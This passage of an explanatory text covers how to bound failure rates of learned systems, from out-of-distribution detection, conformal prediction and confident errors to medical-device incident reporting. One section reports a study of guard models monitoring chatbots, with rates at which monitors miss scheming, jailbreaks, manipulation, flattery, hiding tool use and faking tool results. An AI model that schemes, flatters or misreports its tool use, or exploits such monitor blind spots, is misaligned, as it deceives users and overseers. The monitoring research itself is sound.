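R_in is a detector's error on familiar inputs, R_out is its error on foreign ones, and α is the share of inputs that are foreign. (In the full setting, R_in also includes misclassifying a familiar input.) Detection is learnable if some procedure, given enough familiar examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible error, whichever foreign inputs in the range under study appear. Ordinary learning theory can guarantee this for any distribution because the training and test examples come from the same one, but here the training examples are all familiar inputs and provide no information about R_out.

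Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable if the foreign inputs are unrestricted. If the same image can be either familiar or foreign, the best decision about it depends on how common it is among foreign inputs, and the training data includes none of those. They also prove that, even without this overlap, detection with standard fully connected networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a growing training set would eventually include every familiar input, and the detector could treat all others as foreign. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, although their theory allows detection of images that clearly differ from the training data in both content and style.

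Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, are more hopeful. They confirm that a lack of overlap is not enough, because foreign inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones. But if every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every possible familiar input, a simple rule works: accept an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. No foreign input can pass, and false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. (Nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless the familiar inputs also lie within a region of limited size.)

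This rule is a nearest-neighbour detector with k = 1. It detects every input of a kind that nobody has collected, but this guarantee depends entirely on the gap τ. A hospital can measure the distance between its outpatient and portable images, but not the distance to images from a machine that doesn't exist yet.

### Do detectors answer the wrong question?

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the common scores don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Class probabilities indicate whether the network finds several known classes similarly likely, and feature distances indicate whether the network's features for the input are unusual. Neither score necessarily changes when an input comes from a new distribution.

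Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Telling a cat from a truck doesn't require any feature that separates cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost completely overlapped with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.54. To test how well larger networks' features could separate familiar from foreign inputs, they trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. Even with a very large network trained on internet-scale data, this classifier's AUROC was more than 0.05 short of perfect on difficult foreign images that resembled familiar ones. They regard that shortfall as an error that no detector using the same features can remove.

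Some of the remaining error comes from features irrelevant to the comparison. Keeping only the most useful feature directions raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 0.10 on average. But the researchers needed foreign examples to choose those directions, and the best choice for one foreign set made the detector worse on others.

Class probabilities can be spread out even when an image is familiar, because many ImageNet photographs show several objects and the network divides its probability between them. The network also gave striped textures about the same probabilities as familiar images, so using those probabilities to detect the textures was close to guessing. Across 14 networks, scores based on the output missed an average of more than 60% of images unlike the training data when the false-alarm rate was 5%.

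A system can also handle an unfamiliar input correctly. Engineers want an X-ray classifier to give the same answer if an image is slightly noisy or comes from another hospital, and a detector that flags all such images discards correct answers. Li and colleagues found a direct conflict between detecting unfamiliar inputs and classifying them correctly. Training a network to spread its probability evenly across classes on a set of foreign examples improved detection on most benchmarks, but lowered its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

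Adding a class for "anything else" helped the network detect only foreign inputs that resembled the training examples for that class. The researchers trained the network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, and used cups and skyscrapers as the examples of anything else. It could recognise bottles and cans as foreign, but not hamsters and mice.

### What defenders can reply

Some poor results reflect faulty benchmarks. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) examines a near benchmark whose foreign set included a class on which the network had been trained. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 0.33 to 0.91. But the paper also finds a similar gap between ordinary detectors and a classifier that has seen foreign examples, and describes this finding and that of Li and colleagues as reinforcing each other.

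PRISM handles the example of the dogs better. Li and colleagues mostly examined features from just before the network's output, by which point the network may have discarded anything irrelevant to its classes. PRISM also uses earlier stages, which still carry information about colour, texture and edges. Including them raised the AUROC on medical images to 0.95, compared with 0.84 for Mahalanobis distance on the last features alone. Earlier stages help most when unfamiliar images differ from the training data in colour, texture or edges. Gutbrod and colleagues found that another method using early stages detected tumour samples from a different species and a different scanner almost perfectly, but worked much less well on samples from the same scanner that differed only in cell type.

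Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data are easier to handle than the worst cases in the theory. That is plausible, and a detector that catches half of the foreign inputs is better than no detector. But an upper limit has to hold for the data a system receives in use, and average performance on benchmarks cannot show that it does.

### What a detector adds to a limit

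Suppose a detector flags a share r of the uncovered inputs and a person handles those correctly. Only the other 1 − r of them reach the system unflagged. In the worst case it fails on all of these, so the limit from the last section becomes:

failure rate in use ≤ W · p + (1 − r) · q

Any errors the person makes on flagged cases have to be added. "Uncovered" still means missing from the trial, so the company should fit the detector to the trial's images. A detector fitted to the training data could accept a kind of image that the training data included but the trial did not.

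In the X-ray example, W · p was 0.5% and q, the share of portable images, was 1%. The table shows the effect of a detector, with the average detection rates for near medical images from Gutbrod and colleagues in the middle rows:

| Detection rate r | From uncovered inputs | Limit in use |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 1% | 1.5% |
| 8% (highest class probability) | 0.92% | 1.42% |
| 49% (Mahalanobis distance) | 0.51% | 1.01% |
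| 95% | 0.05% | 0.55% |

The company can measure r for portable images by collecting some. If the detector flags 190 of 200, r is at least about 92% with 95% confidence. But the company can also test the classifier directly on those images. In the last section, testing 300 images without a miss reduced this group's contribution to 0.01%, lower than a 95% detection rate would achieve. The correction is therefore most needed for kinds of input that nobody has collected, and nobody has measured r for those.

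Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested whether detection carries over to kinds of unsafe behaviour absent from the training data. They trained a guard model, which reads a chatbot's conversations and flags unsafe ones, without examples of seven kinds of unsafe behaviour. They combined it with two detectors, one using Mahalanobis distance and the other measuring how improbable the text was under a language model. They set the threshold to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations.

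| Unsafe conversations | Flagged by the guard alone | Flagged by the guard with both detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind | 91% | 91% |
| Trying to control the user | 83% | 90% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety rules) | 46% | 70% |
| Extreme flattery | 50% | 60% |
| Scheming | 37% | 51% |
| Hiding the use of a tool | 2.8% | 2.2% |
| Pretending that a missing or failed tool worked | 0.6% | 0.7% |
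| Insecure program code | 0.0% | 0.6% |

Across the seven unfamiliar kinds, the detectors raised the average detection rate from 31% to 39%. (The paper's averages, 39% and 46%, include the familiar kind.) However, no average can be used in place of r. A developer who had collected only the first three unfamiliar kinds in the table would have measured a detection rate of about 73%. If the uncovered inputs in use were insecure code, (1 − r)q would be almost as large as q.

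More varied training data only partly solves this. Feng and colleagues also trained guards on six of the kinds and tested them on the seventh. The added variety helped considerably with hidden tool use and scheming, but for most kinds a single guard trained on all six did about as well as several guards each trained on one. Krumpl and colleagues found similar problems with an image detector that relied on network stages selected using foreign examples. Its AUROC was 0.98 on medical images but only 0.54 on ImageNet, and the best stages changed with the foreign set used to select them.

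Feng and colleagues also tested harmless conversations translated into Swahili. The guard with the Mahalanobis detector flagged 98% of them. After the researchers added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, that share fell to 7.6%. This leaves far fewer false alarms to handle, but it probably also makes the detector less likely to flag harmful conversations in Swahili. The trial therefore has to cover a language before a developer adds it in this way.

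An assessor who can't defend a gap like τ therefore has to set r to zero for kinds that nobody has collected, which brings back the full q. A detector can still lower the limit by revealing what those kinds are. The invented hospitals take about 30,000 portable images a year, so a detector that flagged only a tenth of them would send the radiologists about eight a day. If someone noticed the pattern among the false alarms, the company could collect 300 portable images and test the classifier on them. It would have to draw them at random from all the portable images, because the flagged ones look least like the outpatient images and the classifier may do better or worse on the rest.

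## Errors made with high confidence

The detectors in the last section flag unfamiliar inputs. Other safeguards respond to low confidence in the system's own output. An X-ray classifier can pass an image to a radiologist when its highest class probability is low, and a chatbot can tell the user that its answer is uncertain. These safeguards all miss confident errors, which are wrong outputs to which the system assigns a high probability of being right. Such errors look the same as correct answers until someone verifies the outcome.

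### Calibrated and still wrong

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its record at every level, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and so on. Suppose the invented X-ray classifier states only two levels of confidence, and a year of use gives these results:

| Stated confidence | Images | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 99.99% | 2,970,000 | 297 |
| 90% | 30,000 | 3,000 |

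The classifier is perfectly calibrated. If radiologists read the 30,000 low-confidence images correctly, they prevent 3,000 of the 3,297 errors. The other 297 errors go uncaught because the classifier assigns those predictions 99.99% confidence.

Those 297 errors could be scattered among all kinds of patients, or they could be every image of a collapsed lung behind a metal implant. In the second case, the classifier's confidence for that group would be 99.99% and its accuracy zero. The table would look the same either way, because calibration averages over all images with the same stated confidence. Someone would have to sort the images by implant to see the difference.

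### Hidden stratification

Researchers call this problem hidden stratification when nobody has labelled the group. The standard example also concerns collapsed lungs. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a network trained on 112,120 public chest X-rays. The network's AUC for collapsed lungs was 0.87. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the missed patients had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to treat the condition. In the test set, 80% of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a drain. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

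The network had apparently learned in part to recognise the treatment. The overall figure therefore mostly described patients doctors had already treated, although a collapsed lung can kill if left untreated. In the same paper, a network for hip fractures missed 1.9% of all fractures but 10% of the subtle ones. The test included only 38 subtle fractures, so the upper limit on that miss rate is about 22%.

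Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways of finding such groups. Experts can label likely groups in advance, but only those they think of. They can also look through the errors afterwards, as the radiologist did, but they may overlook a rare pattern. Finally, a program can cluster images by the network's internal features. For the chest X-rays, this produced a high-error cluster, in which 17% of patients had a drain, and a low-error cluster, in which 84% did. For a set of bone X-rays, clustering failed to separate images with metal hardware from the rest.

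The problem persists partly because the groups on which a system fails don't always match the information developers have about their images (*Beyond Metadata*, 2026). According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), performance can also fall because of properties of the image signal that no clinical record mentions, and these variations can be too subtle for a detector of unfamiliar inputs to catch. Clustering can miss a failing group too, because the network's internal features may leave out whatever sets that group apart.

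### Abstention

A system abstains when it passes a case to someone else instead of answering. Abstaining on its least confident cases usually lowers its error rate on the rest, but it then answers fewer cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) shows how to choose the confidence threshold for abstaining so that the error rate among answered cases has a guaranteed upper limit.

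The method takes m verified cases that were not used in training and sorts them by the network's confidence. It tries a threshold, counts the errors among the cases above it, and calculates the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on their error rate. If the limit is below the target, it tries a lower threshold, and otherwise a higher one. The search takes about log₂ m steps, and the method divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among them so that all the limits hold at once with probability at least 1 − δ.

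They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with about 5,000 verified cases for choosing the threshold and a δ of 0.001:

| Target for the error rate | Share of new cases answered | Error rate on those cases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.5% |
| 5% | 96% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 85% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 79% | 0.9% |

The network avoided almost nine tenths of its errors by declining to answer a fifth of the cases. It still made about 36 confident errors on the roughly 3,900 photographs it answered. On the harder ImageNet photographs, another network got 10% wrong among the 60% it was most confident about.

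Guaranteeing a much lower error rate would require more verified cases. Even if all 5,000 cases had been above the threshold and error-free, the 95% limit would have been about 1 in 900. Guaranteeing 1 in 10,000 takes about 58,000 error-free answered cases, almost twice the 30,000 that an ordinary trial needs, because the search tries 16 or 17 thresholds. More cases also can't remove the confident errors. If the X-ray classifier gives the implant images the same confidence as millions of ordinary ones, any threshold that excludes the implant images excludes those ordinary ones too.

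### Conformal prediction

Another approach, conformal prediction, gives a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains its most common form.

Suppose a classifier divides its probability among several diagnoses, and a hospital will accept an error level α of 5%. The hospital collects n verified cases that played no part in training, called calibration cases. For each, it calculates a score:

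s = 1 − (probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis)

A confident error has a score close to 1. The hospital sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cut-off q. With 99 cases and α = 0.05, that is the 95th score. For each new patient, the set contains every diagnosis with a probability of at least 1 − q. If q is 0.7, an image with 60% for pneumonia, 35% for heart failure and 5% for normal gets the set "pneumonia or heart failure", and a doctor has to decide between them.

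If there are no ties among the scores, the chance that the set contains the correct diagnosis satisfies:

1 − α ≤ P(correct diagnosis in set) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

This holds for any n and any classifier, though a poor classifier gives large sets. It holds because the new patient's score is equally likely to fall in any position among the n + 1 scores, so it is among the lowest 95% about 95% of the time. This assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the old and new cases would not change their joint probabilities (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). A change in the mix of patients after calibration violates this assumption.

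The guarantee allows confident errors as long as they are rarer than α. If α is 5%, the 297 implant images among 3 million hardly affect the cut-off, and the sets for all 297 images can leave out the correct diagnosis.

### The same barrier as a trial

The hospital could choose a much smaller α, but then it needs more calibration cases. If the position (n + 1)(1 − α) is greater than n, no score occupies it, and the only safe set is one that contains every possible diagnosis. To avoid this, n has to satisfy:

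(n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n, which gives n ≥ 1/α − 1

An informative conformal guarantee at 1 in 10,000 therefore needs at least 9,999 verified cases, fewer than the 30,000 needed for a trial. But the two guarantees differ. The conformal guarantee averages over all the calibration sets the hospital might have drawn, while the hospital will use only the one it has.

With exactly 9,999 cases, the cut-off is the highest score. The chance that the true error rate for this cut-off exceeds some value x is (1 − x)^n, the formula behind the rule of three. For x = 1 in 10,000 it is 37%, and it falls to 5% only at x = 1 in 3,300. A hospital that wants 95% confidence in its own cut-off needs as many cases as a failure-free trial:

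| Error level | Fewest cases for an informative set | Fewest cases for 95% confidence in one cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 9 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 99 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These are minimums. To keep sets from being much larger than necessary, *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (2021) suggests a rule of thumb of about 1,000 cases at a level of 1 in 10 and about 10,000 at 1 in 1,000.

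A conformal prediction guarantee limits how often the prediction sets miss the true outcome. Coppola and Mazo (2025), in *On Training-Conditional Conformal Prediction and Binomial Proportion Confidence Intervals*, criticise several papers on the safety of control systems for treating it as a limit on how often the system fails. Suppose each test run counts only as safe or unsafe. The conformal set for the next run is either "safe" or "safe or unsafe", and the second rules nothing out. If the system is unsafe more often than the target error rate, the method can meet its guarantee only by returning the second set often enough. Coppola and Mazo recommend ordinary binomial limits such as Clopper–Pearson for bounding a failure rate.

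### Controlling other kinds of loss

Some errors are partial. A program that outlines polyps in images of the gut may find most of a polyp and miss its edge. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to any loss that has a maximum B and that never rises as the system becomes more cautious. Let λ be the degree of caution and R(λ) the average loss on n calibration cases. The method picks the smallest λ for which:

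(n/(n + 1)) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

The second term allows for the worst possible loss on the next case, so the expected loss on that case is at most α.

For the polyps, the loss was the share of polyp pixels missed, and the target α was 10%. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 calibration images, the average loss was 9.9% with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The average met the target, but the loss on many individual splits must have exceeded it.

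With B = 1, the second term alone requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, so a target of 1 in 10,000 again takes 9,999 cases, even if none of them shows any loss. The method can fail badly if more caution sometimes increases the loss. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) proves a weaker guarantee for that situation, in which the loss may exceed α by an amount on the order of √(log m/n), where m is the number of settings tried. For 100 settings and 10,000 cases, that is about 2%, so the guarantee is too weak to be useful for a target of 1 in 10,000.

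### A guarantee for the average patient

Angelopoulos and Bates describe prediction sets that meet a 90% guarantee by always containing the right answer for 90% of people and never for the other 10%. A patient would rather have a guarantee that holds for people like them.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) discusses how close a method can come to a guarantee for every individual. Earlier researchers had proved that such a guarantee is impossible without assumptions about the data when the prediction is a number, such as a change in blood pressure. If patients' measurements vary continuously, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly, so the data can't rule out that the system fails on this kind of patient, and only an infinitely wide range of predicted values would be safe.

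A hospital might settle for a guarantee in every group that makes up at least a share δ of its patients. One way to get it is to demand an error level of αδ overall. If G is such a group, then:

αδ ≥ P(error) ≥ P(G) · P(error in G) ≥ δ · P(error in G)

If the overall error rate is at most αδ, then the error rate in any group G that makes up at least a fraction δ of cases is at most α. To guarantee an error rate of at most 1 in 1,000 this way in every group of at least 1% of cases, the overall rate has to be at most 1 in 100,000, which takes at least 99,999 calibration cases. Barber and colleagues prove that no method gives substantially narrower predictions than this crude one for arbitrary groups.

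The hospital can still calibrate separately for groups that it names in advance, but each group needs its own 1/α − 1 cases. A level of 1 in 1,000 for implant cases takes 999 verified implant images, which the hospital would have to collect deliberately.

### Language models that are sure and wrong

Users can ask a language model how confident it is, and software can route doubtful answers to a person. Whether this helps depends heavily on the model and the task.

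*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) audited question answering by models from six developers. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 out of 100, its stated confidence averaged about 98, but only about 82% of those answers were correct. Accepting only those answers would therefore let through about 18 wrong ones in every 100. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the easier condition and mildly overconfident when the evidence was buried.

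Overconfidence also appears in research mathematics. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it estimated it had at least an even chance of settling. Its estimates were far higher than its actual success rate. Part of the gap comes from the selection, because choosing problems with high estimates favors those whose estimates are too high. Still, its estimates tended to be higher for the problems it settled than for those it did not.

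For deciding when a model should abstain, whether it is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones matters more than its overall level of confidence, because a threshold can correct for a model that is uniformly too confident. This ranking isn't reliable either. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), three of four models stated higher confidence when they were right, and Meta's Llama-4-Scout did the reverse. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on the narrow task of guessing an author's age. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the guess was right or higher when the guess was wrong.

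More capable models do not necessarily estimate their own accuracy better. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) gave 15 models 200 questions and scored the squared difference between each stated probability and the result. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models did not always improve on older ones, though two models scored better than the human tester.

### Do tests teach models to guess?

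*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by OpenAI researchers, argues that the way developers train and test models produces confident falsehoods.

Kalai and colleagues first consider pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can only memorise them. Using the Good–Turing estimate from an earlier section, they show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but it doesn't learn to do so often enough by imitating the text.

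Later training could teach it, but the usual tests reward the opposite. Nearly all of them give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 30% chance of being right then earns 0.3 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is:

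p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses t/(1 − t) points, the expected score for answering is positive exactly when the probability p of being correct is greater than the threshold t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold of 75%, 9 for 90%, and 9,999 for 99.99%.

Scoring does encourage overconfidence, and the proposed penalties are easy to try. But the argument doesn't establish how much of today's overconfidence comes from scoring. Penalties also help only if the model can distinguish its doubtful answers from its sound ones. A model that assigns 98% confidence to an answer will give it under a 90% threshold, even if such answers are wrong 18% of the time.

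### Second models and human reviewers

Since a system can't flag errors it makes with high confidence, developers often add a checker. If the system fails at a rate p and the checker misses a share m of those failures, the rate of undetected failures is p · m. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses and its checker misses 1 failure in 100, undetected failures would occur once in a million uses.

That calculation assumes independence, meaning that the checker is as good on the system's failures as on other errors. Suppose instead that the checker shares a fraction c of the system's failures and always misses those, but misses only 1 in 100 of the rest. The rate after checking is p · [c + (1 − c) · 0.01]:

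| Share of failures that the checker shares | Failure rate after checking |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1 million |
| 1% | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 92,000 |
| 50% | 1 in 20,000 |

Language models share many errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

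*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 models tested got the same 160 problems wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a standard benchmark. If each model had failed half the time and independently of the others, all 37 would fail together on about one in 137 billion problems. Some of the 160 may have a wrong answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer more often if they were more accurate. When one model checks another's answers, replacing the checker with a more accurate model may therefore improve the pair less than the new model's score suggests.

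People make different mistakes from software, but they can adopt its mistakes once they see its answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced chose correctly about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 45%. If reviewers caught 45% of a classifier's errors, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fall only to about 1 in 18,000.

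Reviewers may catch even fewer errors in ordinary use than they did in the experiment. It included 12 wrong suggestions among 40 mammograms, so the radiologists had frequent reminders that the system could be wrong. A reviewer who meets one error in 10,000 cases has far less reason to look closely, much like safety drivers who watch the road less as their car improves. Reviewers can avoid the system's influence by recording an answer before seeing its output, but this loses most of the saving in work.

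An assessor can include a checker in an upper limit by measuring m on verified failures of the system. Suppose the X-ray classifier passes its trial of 3,000 patients without a miss, and the company separately gathers 100 images that the classifier gets wrong. If the reviewers catch all 100 while working as they would in the hospital, the limit for classifier and reviewers together is about 1 in 22,000, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the classifier alone. (Each of the two limits is set at 97.5% confidence so that both hold together.)

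This works only if the 100 images are a random sample of the failures that will occur in use. The trial produced no failures, so the company has to find them elsewhere and will mostly find errors that somebody has already noticed. Reviewers may miss every error in a group that nobody has noticed, so m could be 1 for that group, which brings the limit back to 1 in 1,000.

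## Incident reports on medical devices after approval

A failure that both the trial and the reviewers missed can still be discovered in use if someone notices the harm and reports it. Post-market surveillance is the collection and analysis of safety information about a product after a regulator authorises its sale. For medical devices, it relies heavily on reports of individual incidents. The United States publishes these reports, so researchers can check how well this surveillance works for learned software.

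### From a failure to a recall in the United States

Suppose the invented X-ray classifier misses a collapsed lung in an American hospital and the patient nearly dies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, requires manufacturers, importers and "user facilities" such as hospitals to report such incidents (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025, *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*). Individual doctors and patients may report them but don't have to.

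A death or serious injury is reportable if the device may have caused or contributed to it, even through a user's mistake or poor labelling. An injury is serious if it threatens the patient's life, does permanent damage, or needs treatment to prevent permanent damage. A malfunction, in which the device does not perform as intended, is reportable if a recurrence would be likely to cause a death or serious injury, even if nobody was harmed the first time.

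The deadlines run from the day the manufacturer or hospital learns of the event. The last column gives the deadlines in the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation.

| Event | US manufacturer | US hospital | EU manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 days | 10 working days | 10 days |
| Serious injury | 30 days | 10 working days | 10 days if unexpected, otherwise 15 |
| Malfunction that could cause either | 30 days | No duty to report | 15 days |
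| Event that calls for urgent action to protect public health | 5 working days | No separate deadline | 2 days |

The near-fatal miss counts as a serious injury, so the hospital has to report it to the manufacturer, which has to report it to the FDA. If a radiologist had caught the same miss in time, it would count as a malfunction at most, and the hospital would not have to report it to anyone.

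The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. A report there doesn't establish that the device caused the event. If the manufacturer investigates and finds a fault, a recall may follow. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* (Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues, 2024) gives the FDA's definition of a recall as a manufacturer's removal or correction of a marketed product that the agency considers to be in violation of the laws it administers. Manufacturers start nearly all recalls themselves, although the FDA can order one. When they correct or remove a device to reduce a risk to health, they have ten working days to notify the agency. For software the correction is often an update, so a recalled program may stay on the hospital's computers.

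### The European rules

Besides reporting individual incidents, manufacturers in the EU must have a surveillance plan under the 2017 regulation that sets out how they will collect data on the device in use. For all but the lowest-risk devices, they must also write a periodic safety update report, every year for the higher risk classes and at least every two years for the class below them. The report must include the volume of sales, an estimate of how many people use the device and, where practicable, how often they use it. Calculating an incident rate from a count of incidents requires these figures, but most of the reports are not public.

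Manufacturers must also tell regulators about a statistically significant rise in incidents that are not individually serious. This duty could expose a pattern of small errors if users report them to the manufacturer. When a manufacturer corrects or withdraws a device for safety reasons, it sends users a field safety notice, which national regulators publish. These notices cover anything from labelling errors to malfunctioning algorithms, according to Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*.

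The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes much medical AI. The provider has to monitor the system's performance for as long as it is in use, the system has to keep logs automatically, and the organisations that use it have to watch for problems and report them to the provider. These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The later date is for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

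For medical devices, the AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires incident reports only for breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, because the device rules already cover injuries. The logs may matter more, since they could show how many times a system was used.

### Why a quiet error seldom becomes a report

Suppose the classifier misses a collapsed lung behind a metal implant, and the patient gets worse over the next day. A doctor orders a CT scan, finds the collapse and treats it. To everyone involved, this looks like an illness that took a day to diagnose. A report reaches the FDA only if someone goes back to the first X-ray, sees that the classifier failed to flag the collapse, decides that this was a malfunction, and finds the time to write it up.

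Even a doctor who went back and found that the classifier had missed a collapsed lung might not call it a malfunction. If the manufacturer states that the classifier finds 95% of collapsed lungs, a single miss is consistent with that claim. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that estimates an 80% chance of disease for a patient who turns out not to have it. This one case doesn't show that the estimate was wrong, because it left a 20% chance that the patient was healthy. If the device gives the same estimate for each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is plainly miscalibrated, but nobody reporting on one patient can see that.

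Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may ignore it, and they don't normally report it. A model can also get worse because the hospital's patients have changed, and MAUDE has no category for that. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers tell the FDA every quarter about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use. This would give regulators some warning of distribution shift, although a manufacturer can report only the changes it knows about.

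### What the American reports contain

Babic and colleagues collected the MAUDE reports on AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023 and linked 943 reports to a set of 823 cleared devices. Of these reports, 319 concern a laboratory instrument that identifies microbes and 275 concern a home blood glucose meter.

They state that more than 98% of the events came from fewer than five devices, compared with about 85% for devices without AI. The 98% figure seems too high given their own table, which sorts the reports into 20 product types. The four largest types account for 776 of the 943 reports, or 82%. Still, reports are scarce for most devices. Ren and colleagues searched MAUDE for 903 AI devices and found reports on only 52.

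The reports contain little that would help identify a cause. All 943 lack the location of the event, and about a third lack its date. Location is also missing from 90% of reports on medical devices in general, but it matters more for learned systems because their failures depend heavily on where people use them. Twenty reports of missed collapsed lungs from a single intensive care unit would suggest a different cause than the same number from 20 different hospitals.

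Two of the reports record deaths, both of people who used the glucose meter. In one, a woman reported her husband's death, which later proved unrelated to the device. In the other, the user had many health problems and nothing indicated that the meter was involved. Another report records an injury to a patient whose heart scan had wrongly come back negative. The manufacturer traced that error to a human analyst who had worked on the scan, not to the software.

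The number of reports is also a poor guide to how dangerous a device is. Many of the reports about the glucose meter described mistakes by its users, such as using an expired test strip. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients' heart rhythms remotely had only two reports, but in both it failed to send an emergency alert to the right people. Babic and colleagues add that a manufacturer with many reports may just be more diligent about filing them.

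### Recalls

Ren and colleagues also found that manufacturers had recalled 43 of the 903 devices by the end of August 2024, half of them within 458 days of authorisation. In 458 days, the invented hospitals would run the X-ray classifier on nearly 3.8 million patients, and a fault that affected 1 patient in 10,000 would cause about 380 serious misses.

Ren and colleagues compared devices with and without a clinical performance study. The last column gives estimates from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences between devices. These estimates are for a typical radiology device that combines hardware and software and has no known incidents, with 95% intervals in brackets.

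| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Modelled risk of recall within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2% to 12.7%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6% to 16.8%) |
| No information | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6% to 19.2%) |

Before adjustment, devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as devices with one. In the model, their risk is only about a third higher, partly because the prior pulls weak effects towards zero. Ren and colleagues emphasise the devices with no information, for which the model estimates a recall rate 1.39 times that of devices with a study. The interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the data are also compatible with no difference. The researchers counted a factor as raising the risk if the model gave at least an 80% probability that it did, which is a lenient standard.

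Hardware made a clearer difference. Manufacturers recalled 12.1% of devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1% of software-only devices. After adjustment, the recall rate for devices with hardware was 4.5 times as high (1.9 to 10.7). Some of these recalls may therefore have had nothing to do with the learned part of the device.

Twenty-two of the 43 recalled devices appeared neither in MAUDE nor among the field safety notices of 18 European countries, so the absence of reports is only weak evidence that a device is safe. The researchers searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some reports. Manufacturers also find faults in other ways, such as through their own tests. They recalled 27% of the 77 devices that did appear in at least one database, compared with 2.7% of the rest. This difference may overstate how well a report or notice predicts a recall, because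 a European notice may announce the same correction that the FDA counts as a recall.

### Why reports alone give no failure rate

A count of reports becomes a failure rate only with two further numbers:

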